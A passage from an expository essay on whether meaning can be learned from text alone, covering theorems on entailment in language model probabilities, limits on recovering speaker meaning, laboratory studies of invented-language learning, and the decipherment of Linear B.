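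Real text is a less consistent source of evidence than this learner's questions, because authors disagree. If a text can equate two expressions whenever at least one author thinks them equal, even an unlimited supply of such statements may not be enough to determine whether they mean the same. But real text also offers other clues, because people do much more in writing than state that things are equal. Merrill and colleagues leave those clues for later work, and they say that they have proved nothing about natural languages.

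### Entailment in the probabilities

One of those other clues is that people tend not to say what they have already made obvious. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) tried to show that this habit leaves information about meaning in the probabilities of sentences. They concentrated on entailment. A sentence x entails a sentence y if y is true in every situation where x is true. For example, "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat".

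One theorem concerns speakers who choose each sentence at random from those they believe. For these speakers, x entails y exactly when "x, then y" is as probable as "x, then x". A learner could therefore test for entailment by counting how often sentences follow one another, without knowing what the sentences mean. Suppose a speaker is equally likely to believe that John has no cats, one cat or two, and the language has only three sentences: "John has no cat", "John has a cat" and "John has two cats". "John has a cat" counts as true if he has two. Only a speaker who believes John has two cats can say "two cats", and that speaker has two true sentences to choose from each time. So "two cats" followed by "a cat" has a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12, and "two cats" said twice has the same probability, because "two cats" entails "a cat". "A cat" does not entail "two cats". "A cat" followed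 by "two cats" also has a probability of 1/12, but "a cat" said twice has 5/12, because speakers who believe John has one cat can say nothing else.

Nobody talks like this, so the paper goes on to speakers who follow the philosopher Paul Grice's principle of being informative without wasting words. After saying x, such a speaker says y with a probability proportional to exp(αI − c). Here I is the information that y adds for a listener who has already taken in x, c is the cost of saying y, such as its length, and α sets how heavily information counts. If x entails y, then y adds nothing after x, just as y adds nothing after y. This gives an equation, in which "stop" means that the text ends there:

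p(x, y) / p(x, stop) = p(y, y) / p(y, stop)

Dividing by the probability of stopping removes the effect of how common each opening sentence is. When x entails y, both sides depend only on the effort of saying y compared with stopping. If a predictor had learned these speakers' habits perfectly, its probabilities would therefore be enough to work out which sentences entail which, without any labelled examples of entailment. This is knowledge of conceptual role but not of reference, since the equation would also hold if every speaker had been writing about something else.

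The theorem was slightly too strong. According to a later erratum, the two sides can also match when y nearly contradicts x. In most situations where x is true, such a y is false and speakers avoid it. In the few where y is also true, it is very informative, and the two effects can cancel out on average.

A perfect predictor is also hard to obtain. Merrill and colleagues estimate that a learner who only counted sentences would need about 10¹⁰ of them to apply the test to four-word sentences, roughly as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Each extra word multiplies the requirement by about 21, so ten-word sentences would need about 10¹⁷. A neural network can estimate the probability of a sentence it has never seen, which should help. But the equation includes the probability of saying y twice in a row. People rarely do that, so getting this probability badly wrong barely increases a model's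 training loss. In a toy language with three possible situations and seven utterances, the test separated entailed pairs from the rest, though imperfectly. A model that predicted each utterance from the previous two did better than one that only counted whole texts.

The paper also proves a more general theorem, which doesn't assume that speakers follow Grice and applies to any relation between meanings, such as entailment. If at least one text changes in probability whenever two ways of assigning meanings to sentences disagree about the relation, then the probabilities of texts determine the relation. The proof gives no method for working it out. Merrill and colleagues consider the condition safe because meaning obviously influences what people say. But meaning could influence what people say without every such disagreement changing the probability of a text. The three-sentence library of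 *mip* and *dax* fails the condition. Its strings are the same whether the lines are about condiments or animals, but swapping the outer words of a line would keep its meaning only if the lines were about condiments.

In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the equation on real models, from the small GPT-2 to a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters. They used pairs of English sentences already labeled for whether one sentence entailed the other. On four broad collections, the models' probabilities separated entailment from non-entailment clearly better than chance, and better than sentence length did. Models that predicted text better also separated the pairs better. In one model they followed through training, the separation improved sharply on three of the collections after about a billion tokens.

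In the broad collections, the test worked backwards, with the entailed sentence usually *more* likely to come next. The theory predicts that someone who has just said "I have two cats" should hardly ever add "I have a cat". Merrill and colleagues looked for the reason in books, news, Wikipedia and online reviews, and found that people repeat themselves much more than Grice's ideal speaker would. Depending on the source, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed from the five sentences before them, compared with about one in 100,000 under the theory. Some writers were repeating themselves for emphasis, like the reviewer who complained about a lemon in a beer and added, "Not an orange- a lemon." Others were summing up or drawing a conclusion. Drawing conclusions might explain the reversal, but this explanation is still tentative, and the original test worked better than the reversed one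 for sentences with "and" and "or" and for most of those with numbers.

One of the smaller tests gives some evidence that repeating words from the sentence before is not the only reason an entailed sentence is likelier. After "Olivia saw Mia", both "Mia was seen" and "Olivia was seen" repeat one name, but the reversed test still tended to favour "Mia was seen", the entailed sentence. Mia is also the name that came last, though, which might explain the preference.

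The models' probabilities seem to contain information about entailment, and most of that information must have come from text. But Merrill and colleagues needed labelled pairs to discover that the pattern ran opposite to the theory's prediction. Someone who had only the probabilities and trusted the theory would have mistaken entailed sentences for unrelated ones. A model can use a regularity to predict the next word without labels, but a researcher needs labels to say what the regularity means. Here the labels came from people who already knew English.

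### How much one utterance reveals

Entailment is a relation between sentences that mostly stays the same from one occasion to the next. Cheng and Cotterell ask how well any listener could recover what a speaker means on a particular occasion from the words alone. In their model, a speaker intends a meaning M in a context C and produces an utterance U. A listener in the same context sees U and infers M. They treat a text-only system as receiving U without C.

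They measure the listener's uncertainty as entropy, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely options. H(M|U) is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains, on average, once the listener has the utterance. It splits into two parts:

H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U)

H(M|U,C) is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains even for someone who knows the context, and it should be small, since people usually understand each other. I(M;C|U) is what the context reveals about the meaning beyond what the utterance reveals. For example, two people have just had dinner and one asks the other, in Mandarin, "Have chewing gum?" Mandarin allows the speaker to leave out the pronoun. At the table, the missing pronoun is obviously "you", but on paper it could be "you", "she" or "they". I(M;C|U) measures how much the context reduces this uncertainty.

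To turn uncertainty into a limit on accuracy, Cheng and Cotterell use Fano's inequality, a standard result from information theory. Let p be the probability that the listener's guess is right, and suppose someone wants to tell the listener the true meaning after the guess. They can first say whether the guess was right, which takes H₂(p) bits on average, where H₂(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. If the guess was wrong, they still have to say which of the other meanings is the true one. With |M| possible meanings, that takes at most log₂(|M| − 1) bits. Together these must cover the uncertainty that the utterance left:

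H(M|U) ≤ H₂(p) + (1 − p) log₂(|M| − 1)

The ceiling is the largest p that satisfies this. It applies to every way of processing the utterance, including the internal activity of a perfect model with infinite training data, because processing an utterance can't add information about what its speaker meant.

Suppose there are ten equally likely meanings, and each utterance leaves two of them open, equally likely, with the context deciding between them. Then H(M|U) is one bit, and the context supplies that bit. Since log₂ 9 is about 3.17, the inequality becomes 1 ≤ H₂(p) + 3.17(1 − p), which allows p to be at most about 0.865. But a listener without the context has to choose between two equally likely meanings, so the best possible guess is right only half the time. The bound is very loose here because it takes account of the amount of uncertainty but not how the probability is spread over the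 meanings. If an utterance instead gave one meaning a probability of 0.865 and each of the other nine 0.015, the uncertainty would still be about one bit, but the best guess would be right 86.5% of the time.

The looseness matters in the Mandarin test. Cheng and Cotterell took 904,996 short television subtitles, each with exactly one pronoun, either present or left out. The speaker's "meaning" was which of twelve pronouns they intended. Cheng and Cotterell calculated a ceiling of 0.93 or 0.94 (the paper gives both figures). They then trained a small network to identify the pronoun from the internal activity of each of six models, which had between 2 and 14 billion adjustable numbers. Three of the models had been trained on images as well as text. No model passed the ceiling, and none did much better than a rule that copies the pronoun if it is there and otherwise guesses "I", which scored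 0.85.

That 0.85 is less impressive than it sounds, because about 80% of the subtitles contain the pronoun. On the others, the rule must be right only about a quarter of the time. The ceiling of 0.94 is harder to interpret. Cheng and Cotterell count thirteen possible forms, the twelve pronouns and a gap, so the calculation seems to ignore the other words in the subtitle. Those words can help, since a question about who has chewing gum, for instance, is probably not about the speaker. A listener who used them well could in principle beat the ceiling without contradicting the theorem. The test does show that these models got little out of the other words, though Cheng and Cotterell acknowledge that larger models might do better.

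Colours needed a second theorem because shades vary continuously and nobody can recover one exactly. In this theorem, a guess counts as right if it falls within a distance ε of the true colour. Cheng and Cotterell choose landmark colours at least 2ε apart, assign every shade to its nearest landmark, and apply Fano's inequality to the landmarks. Their data come from a game in which two players see the same three colour patches. One describes a target patch, for example as "Darkish red", and the other tries to click on it. Cheng and Cotterell kept 38,975 successful rounds and asked how well the description alone would reveal the target colour. With ε = 0.2, on a scale where each of three colour dimensions runs from 0 to 1, the upper bound on accuracy was 0.70, and all six models scored below it.

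The proof of this second theorem has a gap. It assumes that a guess within ε of the true shade always has the same nearest landmark as the true shade, which is false near a border. If two landmarks are at 0 and 10 on a line and ε is 5, a true value of 4.9 is nearest to the first landmark and a guess of 5.1 is nearest to the second, although the guess is off by only 0.2. So 0.70 should be treated as an estimate rather than a strict limit. The general point hardly depends on this, since "darkish red" covers many shades and a reader can't learn from text alone which one a stranger was looking at.

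### When the context is also text

The argument about pronouns and colours concerns single utterances without their context, not whole libraries of text. Cheng and Cotterell define the context as everything apart from the current utterance. That includes things outside language, such as the dinner table and the colour patches, but also whatever the two people said earlier. The Mandarin test withheld the previous subtitles, which are text, along with the pictures and the sound.

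If T stands for the surrounding text and E for everything in the context that isn't text, the contribution of context splits again, by a standard rule for information:

I(M;C|U) = I(M;T|U) + I(M;E|U,T)

A reader with the whole script lacks only the last term, whose size depends on the kind of writing. In a television script it may be large, because the actors can point at things. A novelist who wants readers to know who has the chewing gum has to say so in words, so the term should usually be small in a novel. In training, a language model ordinarily predicts each word from a long stretch of preceding text, so it is closer to the novel's reader than to someone with a single subtitle. Cheng and Cotterell mention richer contexts as a subject for further work. Their tests don't measure how the uncertainty shrinks as the surrounding text grows, which would be the most useful number for a comparison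 with the library.

The bound limits people just as much as models. A native Mandarin speaker who finds one subtitle on a slip of paper sees the same utterance as a model and lacks the same context.

Cheng and Cotterell also conclude that "what one cannot represent, one cannot learn." This holds for the meaning of one utterance on one occasion, but it doesn't apply to learning a language. The listener in the example with ten meanings is right only half the time but may still know the language perfectly, including which two meanings each utterance leaves open. Similarly, someone who can't tell from "Have chewing gum?" whose gum it is may know very well what all twelve pronouns mean.

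The theorem's limit applies even to a listener with the best possible method of getting from utterances to meanings, wherever that method came from. In the Mandarin test, it came from about 40,000 subtitles, each paired with the correct pronoun. A visitor to the Thai library who knows no Thai has no such pairs to start with, and neither does a model with random weights. The visitor and a fluent Thai reader face the same limit on any single sentence, but only the reader gets near it, having learned the method over years among people who spoke Thai. The theorem doesn't show whether anyone could work out that method from the books.

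## Laboratory studies of people learning invented languages

Psychologists have been teaching people invented languages since at least the 1920s. An invented language lets the experimenter control what the learner receives, which isn't possible with a natural language such as Thai. The learner might get only a stream of syllables, or nonsense words with pictures, or English words in an order English doesn't use. The learner still has a first language, but the experimenter can choose how much it helps.

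### Finding words in a stream of syllables

Before learners can work out what a word means, they have to know where it starts and stops. Speakers don't reliably pause between words, just as Thai writers don't leave spaces between them. But in any language, learners can use the fact that the next syllable is usually easier to predict within a word than across a word boundary. In "pretty baby", *pre* is quite likely to be followed by *ty*, but many syllables could come after *ty*.

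Psychologists measure this with transitional probability. The transitional probability from syllable X to syllable Y is the number of times the pair XY occurs, divided by the number of times X occurs:

P(Y | X) = frequency of XY / frequency of X

The simple learner in the three-sentence library did the same calculation with words when it found that *lor* followed *dax* two times in three.

Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*, tested whether babies are sensitive to these probabilities. They played 24 infants two minutes of monotone synthetic speech with no pauses or stress. The speech contained four made-up words, including *bidaku*, *padoti* and *golabu*, each repeated about 45 times in random order. *Da* always followed *bi*, so the transitional probability from *bi* to *da* was 1. Any of the other three words could follow *bidaku*, each about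 15 times, so the probability from *ku* to *pa* was 15/45, or 0.33. These drops to 0.33 were the only cue to where one word ended and the next began.

A program trained to predict the next syllable would find them too. Once it had learned the stream, its penalty would be zero on the second and third syllables of every word and −ln 0.33, or about 1.1, on the first. Its perplexity would be the cube root of 3, about 1.44, compared with 12 if it guessed at random among the twelve syllables.

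Infants can't say which strings are words, so the experimenters measured listening time by how long each infant looked towards a blinking light while a loudspeaker repeated one string. Infants tend to listen longer to what is new. These infants listened for an average of 7.97 seconds to words from the stream and 8.85 seconds to the same syllables in orders they hadn't heard. A second experiment, with 24 other infants, compared words with strings that spanned a boundary between two words, as *kupado* does in "bidaku padoti". The infants had heard those strings too, but still listened longer to them (7.60 seconds) than to words (6.77 seconds).

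The differences are less than a second. The second difference could also be explained by infants tracking how common each string was, since a string like *kupado* occurs about a third as often as *bidaku*. A 1998 follow-up, *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*, identified transitional probability as the statistic they used. In *Statistical learning* (2025), Aslin and Saffran, two members of the original team, add that learners can also use the frequency of syllable pairs. They report that researchers have since found the same kind of learning with musical tones, shapes and visual scenes, and in other species.

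These babies learned from a loudspeaker, whereas the infants in the Mandarin study that Bender and Koller rely on learned only from live speakers. In that study, by Patricia Kuhl and colleagues (2003), the speakers read to and played with nine-month-old Americans for twelve sessions of about 25 minutes, while other infants got the same material on a screen or as sound alone. The infants who got recordings did not learn the form being tested after about five hours, although the babies who heard nonsense speech learned a different kind of form from a two-minute recording.

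But the infants in the syllable experiment could presumably already tell *bi* from *da* and only had to notice the order of the syllables, whereas Kuhl's infants had to hear a difference that English doesn't use. A live speaker may also have held their attention better. Whatever the reason, infants can learn some kinds of form without another person present.

Some critics doubted that this kind of learning, shown with a vocabulary of four words, would work with one the size of a real language's. Frank, Tenenbaum and Gibson (2013), in *Learning and Long-Term Retention of Large-Scale Artificial Languages*, gave each of four adults from Boston-area institutions a language of 1,000 words. A computer made the words by stringing random syllables together and the sentences by stringing random words together, so the languages had neither grammar nor meaning. As in real languages, a few words were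 very common and most were rare. The most common occurred 8,000 times and the rarest ten times. The four adults listened for an hour a day for ten days, mostly while travelling or exercising, and heard 60,000 words in all. The only pauses in the speech were short silences between sentences.

The next day the four participants listened to 100 new sentences, saw them written out as syllables, and clicked wherever they thought one word ended and another began. Some were right about more than 80% of the boundaries they marked, but all of them marked too few. The weakest of the four did clearly better than the best of four untrained people on the same test. A month or two later their scores had not dropped. After three years Frank and colleagues found three of the four and played them pairs of words, one from the invented language they had heard and one from another participant's. They still recognised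 the most frequent words almost perfectly, but showed no sign of remembering the rare ones.

The sample is tiny, but large enough to show that such learning is possible on this scale. After listening to an invented language for ten hours while commuting, people had lasting memories of many word forms, though the words had no meanings for them to learn.

### Sorting words into classes

Next, a learner has to notice that some words are used in similar ways. In the three-sentence library, a learner who had seen *tob* only in "tob dax lor" had to decide whether "tob dax fen" was also acceptable.

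Reeder, Newport and Aslin (2013), in *From shared contexts to syntactic categories*, studied how adults make that kind of decision in languages without meanings. Learners heard a new word in a single context and had to judge whether it could appear in others. When the familiar words in its class shared many contexts, people extended the new word to contexts where they had never heard it. They were more cautious when the contexts were sparser and had consistent gaps.

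That caution is sensible. Suppose *fen* ends a third of all sentences. If *tob* has occurred only once, the absence of "tob dax fen" is very weak evidence of a rule against it. If *tob* has occurred ten times and *fen* has never followed, the probability of that happening by chance is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%, which begins to suggest a rule. Adults seem to treat missing combinations as evidence in roughly this way, without anyone telling them that a string is wrong.

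But people fail at a problem that seems only slightly harder. In this problem, the language has four classes of words, M, N, P and Q, and every sentence is either an M-word followed by an N-word or a P-word followed by a Q-word. In a 1966 experiment that used letters as words, with three in each class, people learned which letters came first and which came second, but not that M goes with N and P with Q. Several later attempts to teach such pairings also failed.

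Ouyang, Boroditsky and Frank (2017), in *Semantic Coherence Facilitates Distributional Learning*, suspected that earlier experiments were unfair because every word in them was new, whereas a real learner usually knows some of the words in a sentence. In three experiments, they found that familiar words helped people learn the classes only if those words were themselves organised by meaning. For instance, if all the M-words are animals and all the P-words are tools, a learner can remember that one set of new words goes with animals and the other with tools. Knowing the words helps little if both classes mix animals and tools.

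This resembles the *ongchoi* example, where a reader who knew about spinach and garlic could infer what kind of vegetable *ongchoi* was. The contexts are the same whether or not the learner knows the familiar words, so a machine could count them either way. For people, knowing what those words mean helps them notice and remember a pattern that was already in the text.

### Pictures that mirror the grammar

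Real grammar involves more than pairs, and a learner has to discover which words depend on which others. For example, *put* needs an object and a place, while *sleep* needs neither. The best-known evidence that people can't learn such dependencies from words alone comes from two articles by Shannon Moeser and Albert Bregman (1972, 1973). Moeser's 1971 doctoral thesis at McGill University, *The Effects of Semantic Referents on the Learning of Syntax*, appears to describe the same experiments.

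In the larger study, 120 students learned languages of 14 nonsense words, such as GAV, BIF and LIM. Each student saw 40 sentences eight times each, on a total of 320 slides. The hardest of the three languages had two kinds of verb-like words. One kind could appear with just one noun-like word, while the other needed a further word to complete it.

Every student learning a given language saw the same sentences, but the pictures differed by group. One group saw no pictures, and a second saw an arbitrarily chosen figure for each word. For a third group, words of the same class had figures of the same type, so that one class always referred to coloured rectangles, for example. The last group's pictures also mirrored the dependencies between words. A word that needed no companion referred to a change in the rectangle's orientation, while a word that needed one referred to a spatial relation between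 the rectangle and another shape. Because a relation such as "above" involves two shapes, the picture made the grammatical rule seem natural.

The students then chose between pairs of new sentences, one correct and one with a single error, without pictures. The average scores for the hardest language were roughly these:

| What students saw with the words | All rules (of 84; chance 42) | The two dependency rules (of 24; chance 12) |
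|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54 | 13 |
| Arbitrary figures | 45 | 12 |
| Figures that showed word classes | 59 | 13 |
| Figures that showed classes and dependencies | 78 | 23 |

Only the students whose pictures reflected the rule for the dependencies learned it. Arbitrary figures lowered overall scores, probably because the students spent their effort on matching words to figures that followed no pattern.

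Moeser then tested whether the words-only learners had just needed more time. The six participants were two boys of 12, two girls of 15 and two students of 18. One of each pair saw only words, and the other also saw pictures that mirrored the grammar. They went through 80 sentences twice a day for 20 days, a total of 3,200 exposures. On the last five tests, where the maximum score was 105 and chance was 52.5, the three who saw pictures scored 103, 91 and 103, and the three who saw only words scored 52, 55 and 65.

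Meier and Bower (1986), in *Semantic Reference and Phrasal Grouping in the Acquisition of a Miniature Phrase Structure Language*, write that the learners who failed after 3,200 exposures saw sentences paired with pictures that didn't mirror the syntax. But according to Moeser's thesis, there were only three such learners, and they saw no pictures at all. Their failure is therefore directly relevant to a reader who has only text, though three people are very weak evidence of what such a reader can't do.

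This result is even weaker evidence about what the text lacks. Each word occurred in ten of the 80 sentences. A table of which words occurred together would have shown that certain words never appeared without a companion, and that others often did. Three people looked at slides containing this evidence for 20 days without finding it. The extra exposures only repeated the same 80 sentences.

In Moeser's last test, learners saw an unfamiliar word, such as *BUK*, in three correct sentences without pictures, and had to choose which of three further sentences used it correctly. Two of the three learners who had trained with pictures got all five new words right, and the third got three. The words-only learners got one or two each, about what they would get by guessing. One of the successful learners, the 18-year-old, said that she had not pictured anything while answering. Once the picture-trained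 learners knew the grammar, they could learn how to use a new word from text alone, but pictures had helped them learn the grammar.

### Familiar words without the grammar

Moeser's words-only learners had nothing to connect the words to, and nothing in the sentences showed them which words belonged together. Meier and Bower separated these two problems by using words their learners already knew.

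Their language had 14 English words (four shapes, two sizes, two patterns, *red*, *broken* and four spatial relations) and one invented function word, *te*. Unlike in English, the relation came last and modifiers followed their nouns, so "Square te red circle large right-of" meant that the red square is to the right of the large circle. *Te* came before *red* and *broken* and introduced clauses like the English "which is above the triangle". It also had to come before a noun inside such a clause, but never before the object of the main sentence.

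Thirty Stanford undergraduates, ten in each of three groups, saw the same 48 sentences, each for 30 seconds. The control group saw only the sentences. The second group also saw, above each sentence, a drawing of the shapes it described. The third group saw no drawings, but the words in its sentences had endings that showed which of them belonged together, much as Spanish marks agreement in *las ruinas incaicas*. In this version, the example sentence above would be "Square-O te red-O circle-A large-A right-of-O".

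After every six sentences, the students judged six pairs of new sentences, each with one correct sentence and one that broke a rule. No one told them whether they were right.

| Group | Tests 1–4 | Tests 5–8 | Test 8 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 55% | 55% | 60% |
| Words with drawings | 69% | 82% | 85% |
| Words with agreement endings | 69% | 80% | 90% |

The control group knew what a square was, that *large* describes a thing, and that *above* relates two things. In the second half of the experiment, they were still not reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing. They did well on only two of the six rules, and they may have carried one of those over from English: size comes before pattern, as in "large dotted square". On the rules about where *te* could and could not go, they scored 45% and 50% in the second half. When the experimenters asked them afterwards what they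 had noticed, nine of the ten gave rules about particular words. One thought that *te* always came between *diamond* and *circle*. Students in the other two groups could often state the real rules, including those for embedded clauses.

So knowing the words was not enough to learn the grammar, but drawings were not necessary. Agreement endings worked just as well, and they are part of the written words, so a reader would have them even with text alone. Three students in the group given agreement endings said they had imagined the scenes the sentences described, which might have substituted for the drawings, but they scored slightly lower than the rest (71% against 76%).

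Meier and Bower attribute the pattern to how learners group words. From "Square te red circle large right-of", a beginner can't tell whether *red* describes the square or the circle, but either word endings or a drawing would show which. Learners who can group the words correctly can then look for rules about groups. Otherwise, they can only look for rules about individual words, such as *diamond* and *circle*. Earlier experiments fit this explanation. In one set, all the learners saw pictures that gave the meaning of each word, but only those whose sentences also marked the phrases with intonation, function words or endings learned the grammar.

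The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the test sentences kept the agreement endings but came without the drawings. The endings may therefore have helped students choose an answer as well as learn the rules. They also marked the phrases more neatly than the endings in any single real language probably do.

More importantly, no group saw unknown words with agreement endings. Everyone knew the English words, so the experiment can't show whether that knowledge was necessary, and Meier and Bower leave the question open. A 1979 experiment by T. R. G. Green comes closer to testing this. According to Meier and Bower, Green's learners mastered a completely meaningless language in which function words marked the beginnings of phrases. The learners could look at up to 11 sentences at once, as someone reading a book can, but unlike a reader, they also received corrections.

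The visitor in the Thai library couldn't tell which of the frequent strings meant "not". But if some of those strings mark the edges of phrases, the visitor could use them to help learn the grammar long before knowing what any of them meant.

### When meaning predicts usage

Meaning can also help in a way that Meier and Bower didn't test. In real languages, a verb's meaning often predicts which sentence patterns it can appear in. Conwell and Snedeker (2024), in *Semantic Cues Facilitate Structural Generalizations in Artificial Language Learning*, built two versions of a language that differed only in whether verb meaning predicted sentence pattern. The language had 18 verbs and five nouns, each the name of an animal puppet. Sentences put either the doer or the receiver of the action first, and receiver-first sentences ended with the meaningless syllable *ka*. Six verbs allowed both patterns,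 six allowed only doer-first sentences, and six allowed only receiver-first sentences.

Twenty-four English-speaking adults watched videos of the puppets with spoken descriptions over three days and took tests on two further days. Half of them learned a language in which verbs with similar meanings followed the same pattern, and the other half learned one in which meaning and pattern were unrelated. Both languages contained the same amount of distributional information, and the experimenters held back six of the verbs until the tests. Both groups understood sentences with these new verbs, but the learners whose language linked meaning and pattern were better at judging which sentences a new verb allowed and at using the verb correctly.

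People picked up the clue that a verb's meaning gave to its pattern, and used it. Some advantage was to be expected, because the other version gave no such clue, but it was not certain that learners would use it. Conwell and Snedeker cite work on noun classes in which learners relied on how words sounded, even though meaning was the more reliable guide. In their own experiment, both groups had videos and knew what the verbs meant, so it measures the value of a link between form and meaning rather than the value of having meanings at all.

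If verbs with similar meanings occur in similar sentences, a reader who notices two unknown verbs in similar sentences has some reason to think they have similar meanings. But the reader can't tell whether the verbs describe giving or hitting without knowing at least one of them.

### People and small transformers on the same language

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, taught the same invented language, Brocanto2, to people and to transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. Brocanto2 has 13 words for the pieces and moves of a board game, including the nouns *pleck* and *neep* and the verb *klin*. Adjectives and articles agree with their nouns, and the verb follows the object.

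The participants were 102 native Mandarin speakers. Each day for a week, they first heard every word while seeing what it referred to. Then they heard 288 phrases and sentences, each with the matching piece or move on a screen. Half contained a grammatical error. Participants judged whether each was grammatical and immediately saw whether they were right, but no one explained the rules. Their average accuracy reached 79% on the seventh day.

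The networks were small, with two layers and about 15 million weights. One learned only to predict the next token in 144 correct phrases and sentences, without pictures or corrections. At its best, 91% of the sentences it generated were both grammatical and absent from its training text. Another network, trained on labelled examples of good and bad sentences, judged new examples with 100% accuracy.

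These figures don't show that networks learn faster than people. The people judged about 2,000 items in the week, while the prediction network received up to 28,800 presentations (144 items, up to 200 times each). Producing good sentences is also a different test from spotting bad ones. But the prediction network started with random weights and learned a grammar with agreement and fixed word order from strings alone. Moeser's three words-only learners never managed to learn the grammar of their language this way. Because the network received only strings, it learned nothing about game pieces.

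Yang and colleagues also scanned the learners' brains on the first day. For every pair of items, they measured how much the brain's responses differed and how much each network's representations differed, then checked how well the two sets of differences matched. The prediction network accounted for more of the brain's pattern than the other networks did, even though the people were learning from corrections.

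Yang and colleagues say that their results don't establish that predicting the next word is either necessary or sufficient for human language learning. The networks had different training material as well as different goals. The researchers also tried to forecast how well people would do on new sentences a week later. Forecasts from early answers alone had a correlation of 0.27 with the final scores. Adding the brain activity that matched the network trained on corrections raised the correlation to 0.43, while adding the activity that matched the prediction network brought no reliable improvement.

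Another network, which learned from rewards for correct judgements, averaged about 96% on the grammar task, but its internal patterns showed no significant match with the brain's. Two learners can therefore give the same answers while organising the language quite differently internally, so a model's success or a person's failure should be treated cautiously as evidence of how the other learns.

### What a few hours with adults can show

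When people in these experiments learn something from form alone, the form must contain enough evidence for a learner of their kind. The experiments establish this for word boundaries, some word classes and, with help from endings or function words, a fair amount of grammar. They don't show how much the learner contributed. Aslin and Saffran point out that any stream of speech has an infinite number of computable statistics, and that learners must find the few that matter. What they have already learned narrows the search. For instance, a learner who knows some words can start looking for patterns among words instead of syllables.

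Adults bring much of this earlier learning with them, and it isn't always obvious how it affects their results. In another of Moeser's experiments, 42 students learned four-word sentences that described a pair of figures side by side. All the groups had the same words and pictures, and only the word order differed. Students whose sentences described the figures from left to right scored 38 out of 48, while those whose sentences used the reverse order scored about 32. Moeser's explanation is that people who read from left to right look at the left-hand figure first. If that is correct, a habit from reading English made one invented grammar easier to learn than another, although neither resembled English.

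Earlier learning can also make a new language harder to learn. The 15-year-old who trained with pictures for 20 days was the only one of the three who didn't master Moeser's language. She had written "noun", "verb" and "adverb" beside the test sentences, and Moeser suggests that she was fitting the language into the grammar she was learning at school. But Meier and Bower's students had all studied a second language, so they knew that endings can mark agreement, which must have made it easier to see what -O and -A were for. Aslin and Saffran recommend studying infants because they have less of this kind of knowledge, though even the eight-month-olds in Saffran's laboratory had been hearing English since birth.

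Failures are harder to interpret than successes. A person may fail because the evidence isn't there, because they looked for the wrong thing, or because they couldn't keep enough sentences in mind. Moeser's words-only learners failed for one of the last two reasons, since they could have found the pattern by counting. Most of the other experiments lasted between a few minutes and a few hours, so, like a morning in the Thai library, they can't show what someone would notice after years of reading.

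The small size of the languages also limits the conclusions. Frank's thousand words were combined at random, and Meier and Bower's fifteen could be used only to say that some shapes were next to others. Nobody could learn from such a language that debts can be forgiven or that floods follow rain, because its sentences contain no such facts. The experiments are therefore informative about word forms and grammar, but they provide little evidence about whether a patient reader could learn the conceptual roles of words from a very large library. Testing that would require a large body of real text, a reader who couldn't understand it, and a great deal of time.

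## Decipherers, self-taught readers and other real cases

A student arguing with an Indian friend about whether people could learn a written language from text alone decided to try it. The friend supplied a book in Hindi, which the student couldn't read, and the student spent 30 minutes on it without a dictionary.

The student went through the book several times, looking for something different each time. From experience with other books, the student assumed that the layout would be familiar, that spaces probably separated words, and that short, frequent words were probably basic ones. A word at the end of a sentence was unlikely to mean "and", because "and" ought to stand between the things it joins. One character, shaped like an 8 on its side, was easy to spot all over a page. After half an hour the student had identified little more than a question word, something like "what", by using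 the book's question marks.

This anecdote covers one person for half an hour, so the lack of further progress means very little. The one success depended on the question mark, which the student already knew from English. A strict version of Bender's library, which allows no outside information, could not include question marks either.

### What Linear B revealed before anyone could read it

Linear B, a script on clay tablets from Bronze Age Crete and mainland Greece, is the best-documented case of decipherers spending years on texts they couldn't read. Arthur Evans began digging up tablets at Knossos, in Crete, in 1900, and for half a century nobody knew how the signs sounded or what language they recorded. People often said that nobody could decipher an unknown language in an unknown script. Alice Kober, who taught classics at Brooklyn College, thought the problem was even harder, because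 the meaning of the texts was unknown too (*The Minoan Scripts*, 1948).

The first clue was the number of signs. About 89 signs occurred in groups separated by small upright strokes. Chadwick (1970) explains in *The Decipherment of Linear B* that this is far too few for a script with a sign for every word and too many for an alphabet. Each sign therefore probably stood for a syllable, such as *ti* or *pa*.

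Other signs stood alone in front of numbers, and many were recognisable pictures of a man, a woman, a horse or a cup. Scholars could use these signs to sort words into types without being able to read them. If every word in a list came before the sign for a man and the number 1, the list contained men's names. If a word came before the sign for a man and a larger number on several tablets, it was probably an occupation. Bender would have removed these tablets from her library because of the pictures.

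A reader who had worked out the numerals could identify one word without a picture. It came before a number that was the sum of the numbers above it, so it had to mean "total".

Kober noticed that the word for "total" had two forms, one used for men and certain animals and the other for women and other animals, so the language marked gender. The two forms also showed which of two pig signs meant "sow". She then found nouns whose endings changed in a regular way from one kind of list to another, and saw that these changes could reveal which signs had similar sounds.

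If Latin were written in a syllabic script that left out final consonants, *dominus*, *domini* and *domino* would end in the signs for *nu*, *ni* and *no*. Someone who couldn't read the script would see three unrelated shapes replacing one another at the end of the same word, and could infer that they shared a consonant. *Dominus* and *servus* would end in *nu* and *vu*, which share a vowel, as do *na* and *va*, the endings of the feminine forms *domina* and *serva*. Kober arranged eight Linear B signs by shared consonant and vowel without giving any of them a sound. She warned that the arrangement had no validity until more evidence confirmed it.

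Michael Ventris, an English architect, built on this after Emmett Bennett published the tablets from Pylos, on the mainland, in 1951. He counted how often each sign occurred at the beginning, middle and end of words. A few signs were very common at the beginning and rare elsewhere, which is how plain vowels behave in a syllabic script, because a vowel in the middle of a word usually follows a consonant and is written with it as a single sign. Scribes' spelling corrections also helped, since a sign that had been rubbed out probably sounded like the one that replaced it.

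Ventris also worked out a word for "and". One sign, which scholars number 78, often came at the end of a word, including the last word in a series, but the same words also occurred without it. He concluded that it was a separate element attached to the second of two things, like *-que* in the Latin *senatus populusque*, "the senate and the people". The student's rule that "and" doesn't come at the end would have excluded the correct answer.

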